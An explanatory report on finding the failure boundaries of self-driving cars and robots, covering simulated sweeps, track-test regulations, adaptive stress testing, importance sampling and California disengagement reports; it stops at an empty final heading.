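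The left turns were harder for every learned agent. Each agent met 29 gaps that were too short to cross, whether it started from a standstill or was already moving. The expert waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned agents, including TF++, at none. TF++ had stopped at every blocked corridor, so stopping reliably for parked cars did not show that an agent would wait for moving ones.

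These 50% points are better for comparing agents than for setting limits on a car. Three clean runs at one width rule out only failure rates above 63%, and the interval for TFv6's competence boundary runs from 2.59 to 3.14 metres. The expert stopped every time at 3.02 metres and passed every time at 3.26, so any sufficiently steep curve fits its results, and a 99% point can't be calculated from them. More runs would help, because the simulator's results can vary between runs of the same setup. When the researchers ran one setup five times with the same traffic, some runs scored 53.7 and others 32.2. But testing all seven agents already took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

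### Measuring a robot again after retraining

A sweep is easy to repeat on a new version of the software, which helps when it is unclear how far old evidence still counts after an update. Bulat and colleagues ran a sweep on X-Mobility, a learned navigation program for a wheeled warehouse robot. In another simulator, Isaac Sim, they narrowed an aisle with three kinds of obstacle and ran the robot five times at each gap width. The robot could have gone round by a neighbouring aisle, which always stayed open, but it never did.

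They then retrained the whole program on demonstrations that used two of the obstacles, heavy slabs and a mixture of pushcarts and pallets. They left out the third, stacked cartons.

| Obstacle | Clean passes, original | Stops at blocked gaps, original | Clean passes, retrained | Stops at blocked gaps, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy slabs | 23 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
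| Pushcarts and pallets | 6 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Stacked cartons (not in training) | 11 of 35 | 15 of 15 | 35 of 35 | 0 of 15 |

Retraining raised the robot's clean passes from 40 out of 115 to a perfect record, including on an obstacle that the training had left out. But a developer who counted only clean passes would miss that the retrained robot drove into the cartons all 15 times the gap between them was blocked, whereas the original had always stopped. A second version, in which the researchers retrained only the part of the program that chooses actions, also never stopped at a blocked gap.

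The retrained robot did better than the original in every situation where it should have gone ahead, but worse in the only situation where the original had correctly stopped. Even decision accuracy hides this loss, because its average over the three obstacles rose from 0.34 to 0.50. Only the separate counts reveal the loss, and they show how wrong an assessor could be to assume that a new version is no worse than the old one.

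### Trials with real robots

Physical runs cost more than simulated ones, so researchers try to learn more from each physical run. In *Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2021) tested a four-wheeled robot climbing a ramp, mostly in simulation with only a few runs on the machine. They simulated more than 400 combinations of slope (0° to 30°), surface (with or without a sheet of synthetic ice) and speed controller settings. They then fitted a model of the chance of success to the results and set the boundary for acceptable combinations at 80% instead of 50%. In one case with ice on the ramp, a slope of about 22° was not acceptable, and the nearest acceptable slope was 8°.

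They then put the real robot on an icy ramp of about 13°. The model predicted a 52% chance of success with the current controller settings and 80% with new ones. With the new settings, the robot reached the top in all three trials. A robot with a 52% chance of success would reach the top three times in a row 14% of the time, so the trials are consistent with the model's prediction but only weak evidence for it.

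Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, did the opposite and ran every combination on real hardware. They took a general-purpose model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and trained it further on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied three factors:

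- the object's position, on a grid of 121 points
- the height of the table, at 1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level
- the position of the camera that watches the scene, at the back, at the right or between them

The researchers ran 2,331 trials of about a minute each, leaving out combinations that the arm could not reach or that made objects overlap. They graded each trial by how far the arm got in the task, instead of recording only success or failure. For example, coming within 5 centimetres of the block earned 1 point out of 2.

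This complete record let them test a method meant to need fewer trials. Their program started with 30 randomly chosen trials and fitted a model that predicted the score for every combination and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picked the trial likely to be most informative, added the result, refitted the model and repeated the process up to 100 trials. It used the recorded results, so the arm didn't have to move again. Most versions of the method did at least as well as choosing trials at random, and they typically matched random testing's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. For a one-minute task that saves less than an hour, but the saving would matter more on a test track, where each run takes a crew and a closed road.

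The arm's score was most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera's position and least to the table's height. That ranking depends on how far the researchers moved each one. Between familiar and unfamiliar settings, the object moved about 6 inches and the camera about 2.5 feet, but the table only 1 inch. Raising the table by a foot might have affected the score most. Liao and colleagues note this dependence, which applies to any claim that one condition matters more than another.

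They also found that the effects roughly added up. An unfamiliar camera position and an unfamiliar table height together lowered the score by about the sum of their separate drops. If this held generally, testers could vary one condition at a time and add the results instead of filling in a grid of a million cells. But it didn't hold for the imaginary car at high speed in heavy rain, and a tabletop test of three factors over short ranges, scored by partial progress, is weak evidence that failure rates add up on a road. The researchers also ran each combination only once, because the arm seemed to behave consistently, so their map shows where it does badly but not how often it fails at a given point.

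### Test tracks

On a test track, engineers can repeatedly stage the same event with real cars and soft dummies. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out such tests for automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which its system works. The approval authority then picks combinations of speed, lane curvature, target type and target position within those conditions, and conducts or watches the tests.

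For a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the car, the regulators calculated the required boundary instead of measuring it. Let v be the difference in speed between the two vehicles in metres per second. The time to collision is the gap between them divided by v, and the regulation takes it at the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The automated car has to avoid the crash if

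time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term assumes the car brakes at 6 m/s². While it brakes away a speed difference of v, the gap shrinks by v²/(2 × 6) metres, a distance the car would close in v/(2 × 6) seconds without braking. The 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If the car is doing 108 km/h and the other vehicle 72, v is 10 m/s and the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of nearly 12 metres. If the other vehicle is doing 36 km/h, v is 20 m/s and the limit is 2.02 seconds, or about 40 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

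The authority has to test near this line. One method in the regulation sorts cut-ins by the braking needed to avoid a crash. An "avoidable" cut-in needs less than 5 m/s², a "difficult" one needs more, and an "unavoidable" one would end in a crash even with braking at 7.6 m/s². The 7.6 figure comes from a model of a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 to start braking and 0.6 more to reach full braking force. The authority has to include difficult cut-ins in its tests. For unavoidable ones, the manufacturer has to show that the system doesn't switch itself off or abruptly change how it controls the car. Another test checks for excessive caution, which decision accuracy also penalizes. In this test, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

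Track tests suit events like these, in which physics largely decides the outcome. A car that detects the other vehicle and brakes at 6 m/s² today will almost certainly do so tomorrow, so a few runs are informative. A few runs provide much less evidence about whether the car will detect an unusual vehicle. If an authority tests a setting once, a pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. Manufacturers may add simulations of events that are difficult to stage, but under the regulation these can't replace the physical tests.

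Rules for automated valet parking show how a fixed test can fail to measure the point at which a system starts to fail. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that its system can detect. Testers place it in eight positions, including behind a curve, near the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. The car has to stop for it each time and drive on once they remove it. The testers vary the object's position but not its size. To find the size at which the car starts to miss objects, they would have to repeat the test with smaller and smaller ones until the car failed to stop.

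For systems that drive in all kinds of traffic, regulators have moved away from fixed tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers have to show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human. According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the company's safety management, its documented argument for safety and its monitoring of cars in service. One likely reason is that a short list of staged events can represent motorway lane keeping much better than city driving.

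### Conditions that nobody varied

A sweep finds the boundary along one axis while holding every other setting fixed, and those settings can matter more than the axis does. Bulat and colleagues ran a second narrowing corridor, this time between street barriers and a vending machine. SimLingo, which had needed the widest corridor of any agent between parked cars, passed through the narrowest one here, at 2.44 metres. HiP-AD had been the best of the sensor-based agents between parked cars, at 2.51 metres, but now needed 2.85. Neither experiment alone would have shown which of the two agents handles narrow gaps better in general.

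In another experiment, the researchers pushed a vending machine and two waste bins further and further into an open road. TFv6 stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane, and passed cleanly every time only when the objects stuck out furthest. The distance therefore did not explain the stops. To look for the cause, the researchers placed 14 different objects half a metre into the lane, one at a time, with about 8 metres of free road beside each. TFv6 drove past 12 of them every time but stopped for the vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. The researchers acknowledge that four stops in 42 runs are too few to prove that the type of object was the cause, but the stops suggest that it is the next condition to vary.

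Even a good driver can fail where the road is passable. When a vending machine stuck out between 0.49 and 0.68 metres into the lane, the expert hit it in all 36 runs, although the remaining corridor was always at least 2.32 metres wide. A tester who took these crashes as proof that the road was blocked would have marked down TF++ and HiP-AD for getting through.

The UN's lane-keeping regulation lets authorities add tests beyond its minimum. Its suggestions include faded lane markings, traffic lights, wrong-way drivers and emergency workers directing traffic, but not standing water. A crew can stage only the conditions that somebody has thought of. Simulation software can search many more combinations than a crew can stage on a track, but only among the conditions its programmers built in.

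## Searching for failures in simulation

A computer can choose and carry out thousands of simulated runs. How it should choose them depends on what the developers want to learn. A single example of a failure helps them repair its cause, a failure rate helps them decide whether to release the system, and a map of where the system starts to fail helps them set the limits within which it may operate. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) listed 22 studies from 2016 to 2020, of which 18 looked for individual failures and only four estimated a rate or located a boundary. These aims need different algorithms, and developers can draw wrong conclusions if they use a result produced for one aim to serve another.

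### The likeliest path to a failure

A search for any failure at all succeeds too easily, because another car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for the failure that is most likely to happen. Their method has four steps:

1. The developers put the system in a simulator with a probability model of its surroundings, which gives the chance of each sensor error, gust of wind or step by a pedestrian.
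2. At each moment of a run, a search program chooses what the surroundings do next, and the system reacts as it normally would.
3. Every choice costs the program points, and unlikely choices cost more. A run that ends without a failure costs a very large number of points.
4. Over thousands of runs, the program learns which choices keep the cost down. This kind of learning by trial and error is reinforcement learning.

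The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its probability. Probabilities multiply along a run while their logarithms add, so among the runs that end in failure, the one with the lowest total penalty is also the most probable. Suppose a pedestrian can end up in front of a car by making one sudden dash, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or by speeding up slightly three times in a row, with a probability of 1 in 8 each time. The dash has a penalty of 6.9 and the three small changes have a total penalty of 6.2, so the program should settle on the small changes, which have a combined probability of 1 in 512.

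*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used a program to search for collisions between a pedestrian and a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 25 mph. The program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. To help it learn from runs without a crash, the researchers gave it a larger final penalty the further the pedestrian ended up from the car. The driving model ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the program found collisions that exploited this rule. The researchers already knew about this weakness, so the result shows that the method can find a flaw, but not that it finds flaws experts miss.

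Lee and colleagues tested a harder case, a prototype of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 simulated encounters and found failures in 18. In one, a pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft.

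The program steered each encounter towards failure, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In about six million simulated encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X failed about 1.7 times in 10,000. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the other 82 searches found no failure either because none was possible from those starting positions or because the program missed it.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that adaptive stress testing can also settle on one path to failure and overlook a likelier one, and that it depends on accurate models of everyone in the scene. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tends to return crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to repeat the same type. When they added knowledge about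 driving to the scoring, they found a wider range of failures.

One variant compares the old and new versions of a system. The program runs both side by side with the same random numbers, and scores best when the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to look for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor. Developers could use it to check a software update before release.

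### Estimating a failure rate by reweighting

To estimate a rate, testers can make dangerous events common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure for driving. The testers start with p(x), the probability of each situation x in normal traffic, and choose q(x), a set of probabilities that makes dangerous situations more common. They draw n situations from q, run the car in each, and record I(x) as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimated crash rate in normal traffic is then

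(1/n) × Σ I(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes in one of every 20 of those cut-ins. The true crash rate is one in 200,000 encounters. If the testers make half of the simulated encounters dangerous cut-ins, 10,000 runs will produce about 250 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in 200,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 50 million runs to produce as many crashes.

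In heavy traffic, every vehicle makes many choices, and the weight p/q is a product over all the choices that the testers altered. The weights then vary so widely that a few runs dominate the average. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes how to avoid this by altering only the few moves that matter, when they matter, and leaving all other traffic natural.

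The simulator then needs an estimate of how likely each move is to lead to a crash. A program can learn this by reinforcement learning, but the curse of rarity makes that difficult because most moments carry no information about crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes those moments. Training starts in situations where a crash is possible. The program deletes the harmless moments that follow, joins the dangerous ones together as if they were consecutive, and passes information about any crash back along the shortened chain. If only eight of the 600 moments in a one-minute run are dangerous, it learns from those eight. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing vehicles, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping. On test tracks, the Michigan team drove a real automated car among virtual vehicles trained this way, and estimated that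 this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong answer that looks precise. A drone might crash if a sideways gust exceeds four standard deviations from the left or three from the right. If gusts follow a bell curve, it would crash in about one run in 720, almost always because of a gust from the right. A tester who knows only about the weakness on the left might centre the simulated gusts on four standard deviations from that side. A gust from the right strong enough to cause a crash would then occur about once in 800 billion runs. After 10,000 runs, the tester would estimate a crash rate of one in 32,000, with an apparent error of only 2%.

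Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen whenever the sampling misses a failure region. Yang and colleagues see the same risk in driving, where testers use stand-in models of the car to choose dangerous moves. If the real car has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, the simulator will rarely test it. Yang's team therefore uses several stand-ins and adjusts the mixture as results come in.

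Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier that never labels a failure as safe, and use it to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. A poor classifier makes the bound too high, not too low. The guarantee requires that once a system fails, making any condition more extreme never brings it back to success. Driving agents can break this rule. In the narrow-road trials described earlier, TFv6 stopped for objects that stuck out a little but passed cleanly when they stuck out furthest.

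### Testing where the model is least sure

*Level-set estimation* maps the boundary between conditions where a system works and conditions where it fails. It tests mostly in conditions where the outcome is unclear, because runs where the system obviously works or obviously fails add little information. It often uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result at every untested setting and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its predictions are most certain close to settings already tested.

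Suppose testers want to know the speeds at which a car stops at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian. After a few simulated runs, the model might give the predictions below. A negative distance means the car would overshoot.

| Speed | Predicted stopping distance short of the pedestrian | Standard deviation | Gap between prediction and 1 m, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 9.0 m | 1.0 m | 8.0 |
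| 30 mph | 5.0 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 |
| 35 mph | 1.6 m | 0.3 m | 2.0 |
| 40 mph | −3.0 m | 5.0 m | 0.8 |

The next run should be at 40 mph, where the gap in the last column is smallest. The prediction for 35 mph is closer to 1 metre, but it is fairly certain, with only a 2% chance that the car stops too close. At 40 mph there is a 21% chance that the prediction is on the wrong side of 1 metre. The testers run the car at 40 mph, add the result, refit the model and choose the next speed. They stop when the model's confidence is high at every speed or when they run out of time.

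This method saves little when there is only one condition, but it can save a great deal when several conditions interact. It works poorly when there are too many conditions, and also when there are too many runs, because the standard calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of runs doubles. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a method based on a Gaussian process did worse than their own on a driving task that described each scenario with 384 numbers, when testing was limited to 170 tests.

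In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) treated the boundary as probabilistic and looked for regions where the chance of a safe run is close to a chosen value. Their program keeps one collection of driving scenarios and another of possible behaviours of the car's object detector. It runs them in pairs, then breeds new scenarios and behaviours from those that came closest to the boundary. This method found more distinct boundary regions than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm. Engineers could use these regions to build a monitor that switches the car to a fallback, such as stopping on the shoulder, when it approaches the boundary.

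### ROBOGATE's 30,000 simulated picks

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) mapped a boundary with a simpler, two-stage method. A hand-written program controlled a simulated Franka Panda robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to pick up an object and set it down within 3 centimetres of a target. Kim varied eight conditions: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, balance and position, the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joints.

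In the first stage, Kim ran the Franka arm and a second arm with a suction gripper 10,000 times each, spreading the runs evenly over the whole range of conditions. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of its runs and the second arm in 74.3%. For the second stage, Kim divided the range of each measurable condition into ten parts and kept the span in which the Franka had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Kim then ran the Franka another 10,000 times within those spans, and it succeeded in 63.9% of those runs.

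Only 31.1% of the second-stage coverage was in the 30–70% zone, less than the about 40% Kim expected from spreading runs evenly over the narrowed ranges. One likely reason is that Kim chose the range for each condition separately. Together the ranges form a box, but a boundary that depends on combinations of conditions cuts across the box at an angle, so much of the box is far from the boundary.

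Kim then fitted a logistic curve to the 20,000 Franka runs, using friction μ and mass m in kilograms:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the friction needed is

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives a required friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object, 0.56 at 0.5 kg and 0.82 at 1 kg. Above about 1.4 kg, the arm would need more friction than 1.2, the highest value Kim tested. The paper's text gives 0.62 for a 1 kg object, but by the paper's equation the arm would succeed only 39% of the time at that friction.

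To pass ROBOGATE, a robot needs a success rate of at least 92%. According to the fitted curve, this arm reaches that rate only with objects lighter than about 0.25 kg, and objects near that weight also require the highest friction tested. Kim suggests that operators keep friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. These limits treat friction and mass separately, although Kim found that they interact strongly. For an object at both limits, the curve gives a 33% chance of success.

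Kim judged the second stage by how well a broader model, with all eight conditions, predicted failures. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both. That is a small gain for twice as many Franka runs, and some of it may come from having more data rather than from where the runs were placed. Kim also reports 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but this is identical to the figure for the first 10,000, so it may not come from a separate test. The results therefore give little evidence that concentrating runs near the boundary worked better than spreading them out.

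### When a second simulator gives a different answer

Kim plans to check the boundary with 500 runs on a real Franka arm. Until then, the closest evidence on whether it would hold elsewhere is a comparison of two simulators. Kim started with GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and trained it further on LIBERO, a set of tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. The trained model succeeded on 97.65% of LIBERO tests but failed all 68 scenarios in ROBOGATE, which uses Nvidia's Isaac Sim. The other six learned models, including GR00T before the extra training, also failed every ROBOGATE scenario, while the hand-written program succeeded every time.

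The model succeeded in none of its 68 attempts, which rules out a success rate above about 4% in this set-up. The cause of the failure is much less clear. Kim blames differences between the simulators in images, physics and objects, and argues that the set-up was not faulty because the hand-written program got a perfect score. But such a program presumably works from known object positions, so its success is only weak evidence that the learned models received suitable images or that the software carried out their movements correctly.

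Several details suggest a fault there:

- GR00T learned from two cameras, one in front of the robot and one on its wrist. Kim describes ROBOGATE's image source only as a screen-capture camera.
- The software converted every model's output into movement with the same fixed scale. Kim suspects a mismatch of scale in another model, SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of 68 runs.
- The retrained GR00T's runs lasted 2.2 seconds on average, although the limit was 15. Before retraining they averaged 64.3 seconds, which the limit should have made impossible.
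- The models failed even the 20 ordinary scenarios, with standard objects and lighting.

Kim also describes the comparison inconsistently, saying in one passage that the camera, scene and starting conditions were held fixed, but later listing different objects, tables and camera positions among the causes of the gap. The changes to the scene alone, without the new physics, may have caused the model to fail. Kim cites LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark in which models that had scored above 90% fell to nearly zero when researchers moved objects or reworded instructions within the same simulator. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised their training scenes.

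Running the original LIBERO scenes through ROBOGATE's camera and movement software would help show whether the set-up explains the gap in GR00T's scores. If GR00T still scored about 97%, the software would be sound, and Kim could then change the images, objects and physics one at a time. If the score fell sharply, much of the gap would come from the set-up. Either way, a score from one simulator is weak evidence about performance elsewhere. The pass mark also needs to be set carefully, because the retrained GR00T got 49 out of 100 on ROBOGATE's overall score without picking up any objects, mostly for being quick and avoiding collisions.

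### Learned simulators and the boundary

Building a simulated copy of a kitchen or factory takes a lot of work, so some developers use a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the robot's movements. The robot's control program responds to the generated images as if they were real. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven such models show success turning into failure at the right point.

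The researchers moved, rotated or resized objects step by step in two ordinary simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, with ten runs at each setting. From each simulator they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring settings between which the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured these pairs again with new random numbers, because some of the changes would have looked that large by chance. Finally, they ran the same control program in each world model, ten times at each setting.

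On RoboTwin, the best model for each kind of change correctly identified the less reliable setting in 68.5% of pairs for position, 59.0% for rotation and 75.8% for size. When the researchers repeated the runs in RoboTwin itself, the two sets of results agreed in 95% to 100% of pairs. The models underestimated the effect of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one task, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut a robot's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

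A model that put the same sudden drop at −90° would also look wrong in this test, because the researchers chose pairs that straddle the drop in the ordinary simulator. But a developer who relied on that model would set the limit in the wrong place. DW05, the model that best tracked which control programs succeeded more often, still picked the right setting in only 31% of rotation pairs and 29% of size pairs.

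In this test, Zhang and colleagues compared the world models with another simulator. They used a real humanoid robot only to study the type and stage of failures. The results therefore show that these world models poorly reproduce the boundaries of ordinary simulators, but not how closely either matches the boundaries of real robots.

### Pairing a cheap system with a costly one

If a simulator is informative but unreliable, developers can use it to choose which expensive tests to run. Parashar and colleagues start with a few tests on the target system, which can be a real robot or a more realistic simulator, and train a model to predict its failures. They then pick scenarios unlike those already tested, run them in the less reliable simulator and correct the predictions. From the scenarios likely to cause failures, they choose a varied batch to run on the target system, add the results to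 their data and repeat.

The correction compares two averages from the cheap system. For scenarios similar to the one in question,

corrected estimate = A + β × (C − B)

where A is the average predicted severity on the costly system over a small set of scenarios, B is the cheap system's average on that same set, and C is its average over an additional set. Suppose A is 0.50, B is 0.40, C is 0.55 and β is 0.6. The cheap system suggests that the small set was milder than usual, so the estimate rises by 0.09 to 0.59. The value of β depends on how closely the results of the two systems move together. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the cheap system has no influence.

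Across four tasks, the researchers' method found up to twice as many failures as other methods with the same number of resource-intensive tests. With 30 such tests of a four-legged robot, it found severe failures that a rival method missed entirely. The gain depended on how closely a less resource-intensive stand-in matched the system being tested. In one driving task, the stand-in replayed recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. Its correlation with an interactive simulation was only about 0.15 among failures, and using it helped little. In another task, a synthetic copy of real road scenes had a correlation of about 0.5 with the originals in predicting when a car would miss other vehicles. Using the copy raised the share of tests that found a failure from 17% to 24%.

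Searching with a system that takes less compute to run can still steer the search away from failures that occur only on the system that takes more. Choosing varied scenarios reduces this risk but finds fewer failures. In the same road-scene task, a version without that step found failures in a larger share of tests (32%), but they covered a much narrower range of scenarios.

### Conditions outside the search

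Search algorithms can test only the ranges of conditions written into the simulator, which may leave out important ones. In the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors had no errors and that pilots always obeyed a warning after a fixed delay. The program could therefore find failures caused by a slow response, but not those caused by a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignored the warning. ROBOGATE's eight conditions don't include a wet object or one that bends when the gripper closes.

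The driving research that Zhong and colleagues surveyed has a similar gap. They sort driving conditions into five layers: the road, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, and weather and lighting. Of the 22 studies from 2016 to 2020, 21 did not vary temporary changes, and the survey lists no layers for the other one. Only four varied weather or lighting. Companies' private simulators may cover more, but Waymo's cars still drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. Once engineers know about such a failure, they can add closed lanes to the simulator and search thousands of variations, but someone has to discover the first failure by other means.

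## Supervised testing in public before release

Companies test self-driving cars on public roads, with a trained person in the driver's seat, to find failures that nobody thought to build into a simulator. This *safety operator* watches the traffic and takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. If the cars' record is good enough, the company removes the operator, first for testing and then for a commercial service.

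### From the test site to paying riders

On a test site, developers repeat events they already know about. On public roads they meet events they didn't plan and learn how often the operator feels a need to step in. Once the driver's seat is empty, they find out what the car does after its own mistakes. If a supervised car freezes in an intersection, it holds up traffic for a few seconds until the operator drives it away, but a driverless car can block the street until somebody comes to move it. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the agency began to hear of stranded cars as driverless operation increased in 2021 and 2022.

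A large commercial fleet can cause problems that a dozen test cars probably would not, such as overloading the company's phone line. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

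Since April 2026, California has required manufacturers to test with a safety operator and then without one before they apply to run a commercial driverless service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with an operator, six had received one to test without, and only three had received one for driverless commercial service.

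Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, including 4.192 million driverless miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). In the previous year, driverless cars drove only 552,895 of about 4.5 million test miles, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). The driverless share therefore rose from 12% to nearly half in a year. Both totals cover only testing permits and exclude commercial service.

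### What a disengagement report counts

A disengagement is a moment in testing when automated control ends and a human takes over. Under the rules that California replaced in 2026, a company with a testing permit had to report each year the disengagements in which the technology failed and those in which safety required the operator to take control immediately. It also reported its test miles, so journalists and companies could calculate disengagement rates and rank them.

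The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. The invented figures below show why, using three companies that each drive a million miles with identical cars. A "necessary" takeover is one that prevented a collision.

| Company | Roads | Necessary takeovers | Cautious takeovers | Reported | Miles per reported disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | City | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5,000 |
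| B | City | 10 | 190 | 10 | 100,000 |
| C | Quiet suburbs | 1 | 19 | 20 | 50,000 |

Company B looks twenty times better than A only because it leaves out the cautious takeovers. C looks ten times better than A because its cars meet fewer difficulties. Real companies differed in the same ways. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that each company applied its own definition. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out the cases that would have ended harmlessly.

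Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* points out that many takeovers are unnecessary because companies train operators to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, which is a good argument for Waymo's approach. If the simulation is right, B's count of 10 is the best measure of danger in the table. The ranking also creates a bad incentive, because a company can improve its ratio by encouraging operators to wait longer before stepping in. Waymo (2019) reported a lower disengagement rate in a year when its California test miles rose from 352,000 to 1.2 million, but still argued that disengagements alone are not enough to judge safety.

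Statewide totals are also hard to interpret. Companies filed 8,216 reports in 2022 and 6,562 in 2023, a fall of 20%. But Apple filed about 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports. Excluding Apple's reports, the total rose by about half, from roughly 2,200 to 3,400.

### What the reported causes reveal

Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by the part of the driving task that went wrong, such as localization (working out where the car is) or prediction (estimating what other road users will do next).

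| Cause | Share of 2022 reports | Share of 2023 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 30.0% | 9.0% |
| Perception | 20.6% | 12.0% |
| Prediction | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| System (hardware, software) | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Localization | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Control of the car | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Outside the automated system | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Unknown | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The reports do not establish that the industry had largely solved planning by 2023, because the mix of companies and roads changed. The number of companies fell from 23 to 18, and those that stayed may have changed their software, routes or wording. Reports from city streets dropped from 3,908 to 1,580, while those from highways rose from 200 to 1,348. Companies also reused stock phrases, so the 14,778 reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions. Bosch, which joined in 2023, wrote 45% of that year's distinct descriptions, and most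 of them concerned control.

Misjudging what other people would do was the most common specific problem over the two years, followed by inaccurate detection of objects. Operators started 86% of the disengagements, so in most cases the system had not handed over control before a person decided to act. Khan and colleagues also describe an analysis of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, which attributed 14% to faults and 69% to a system that worked as built but wasn't good enough, the kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers.

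The reports are much weaker evidence of where the failure boundary lies, because they mostly name the function that performed poorly and seldom the conditions. None of the 2022 and 2023 descriptions clearly mentioned weather or emergency vehicles. A few described a scene, including a lane blocked by a construction zone in 2022. Such a description isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, but a developer could have used it to choose what to stage on a test track four years before Waymo's freeway construction recall.

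### What companies must report now

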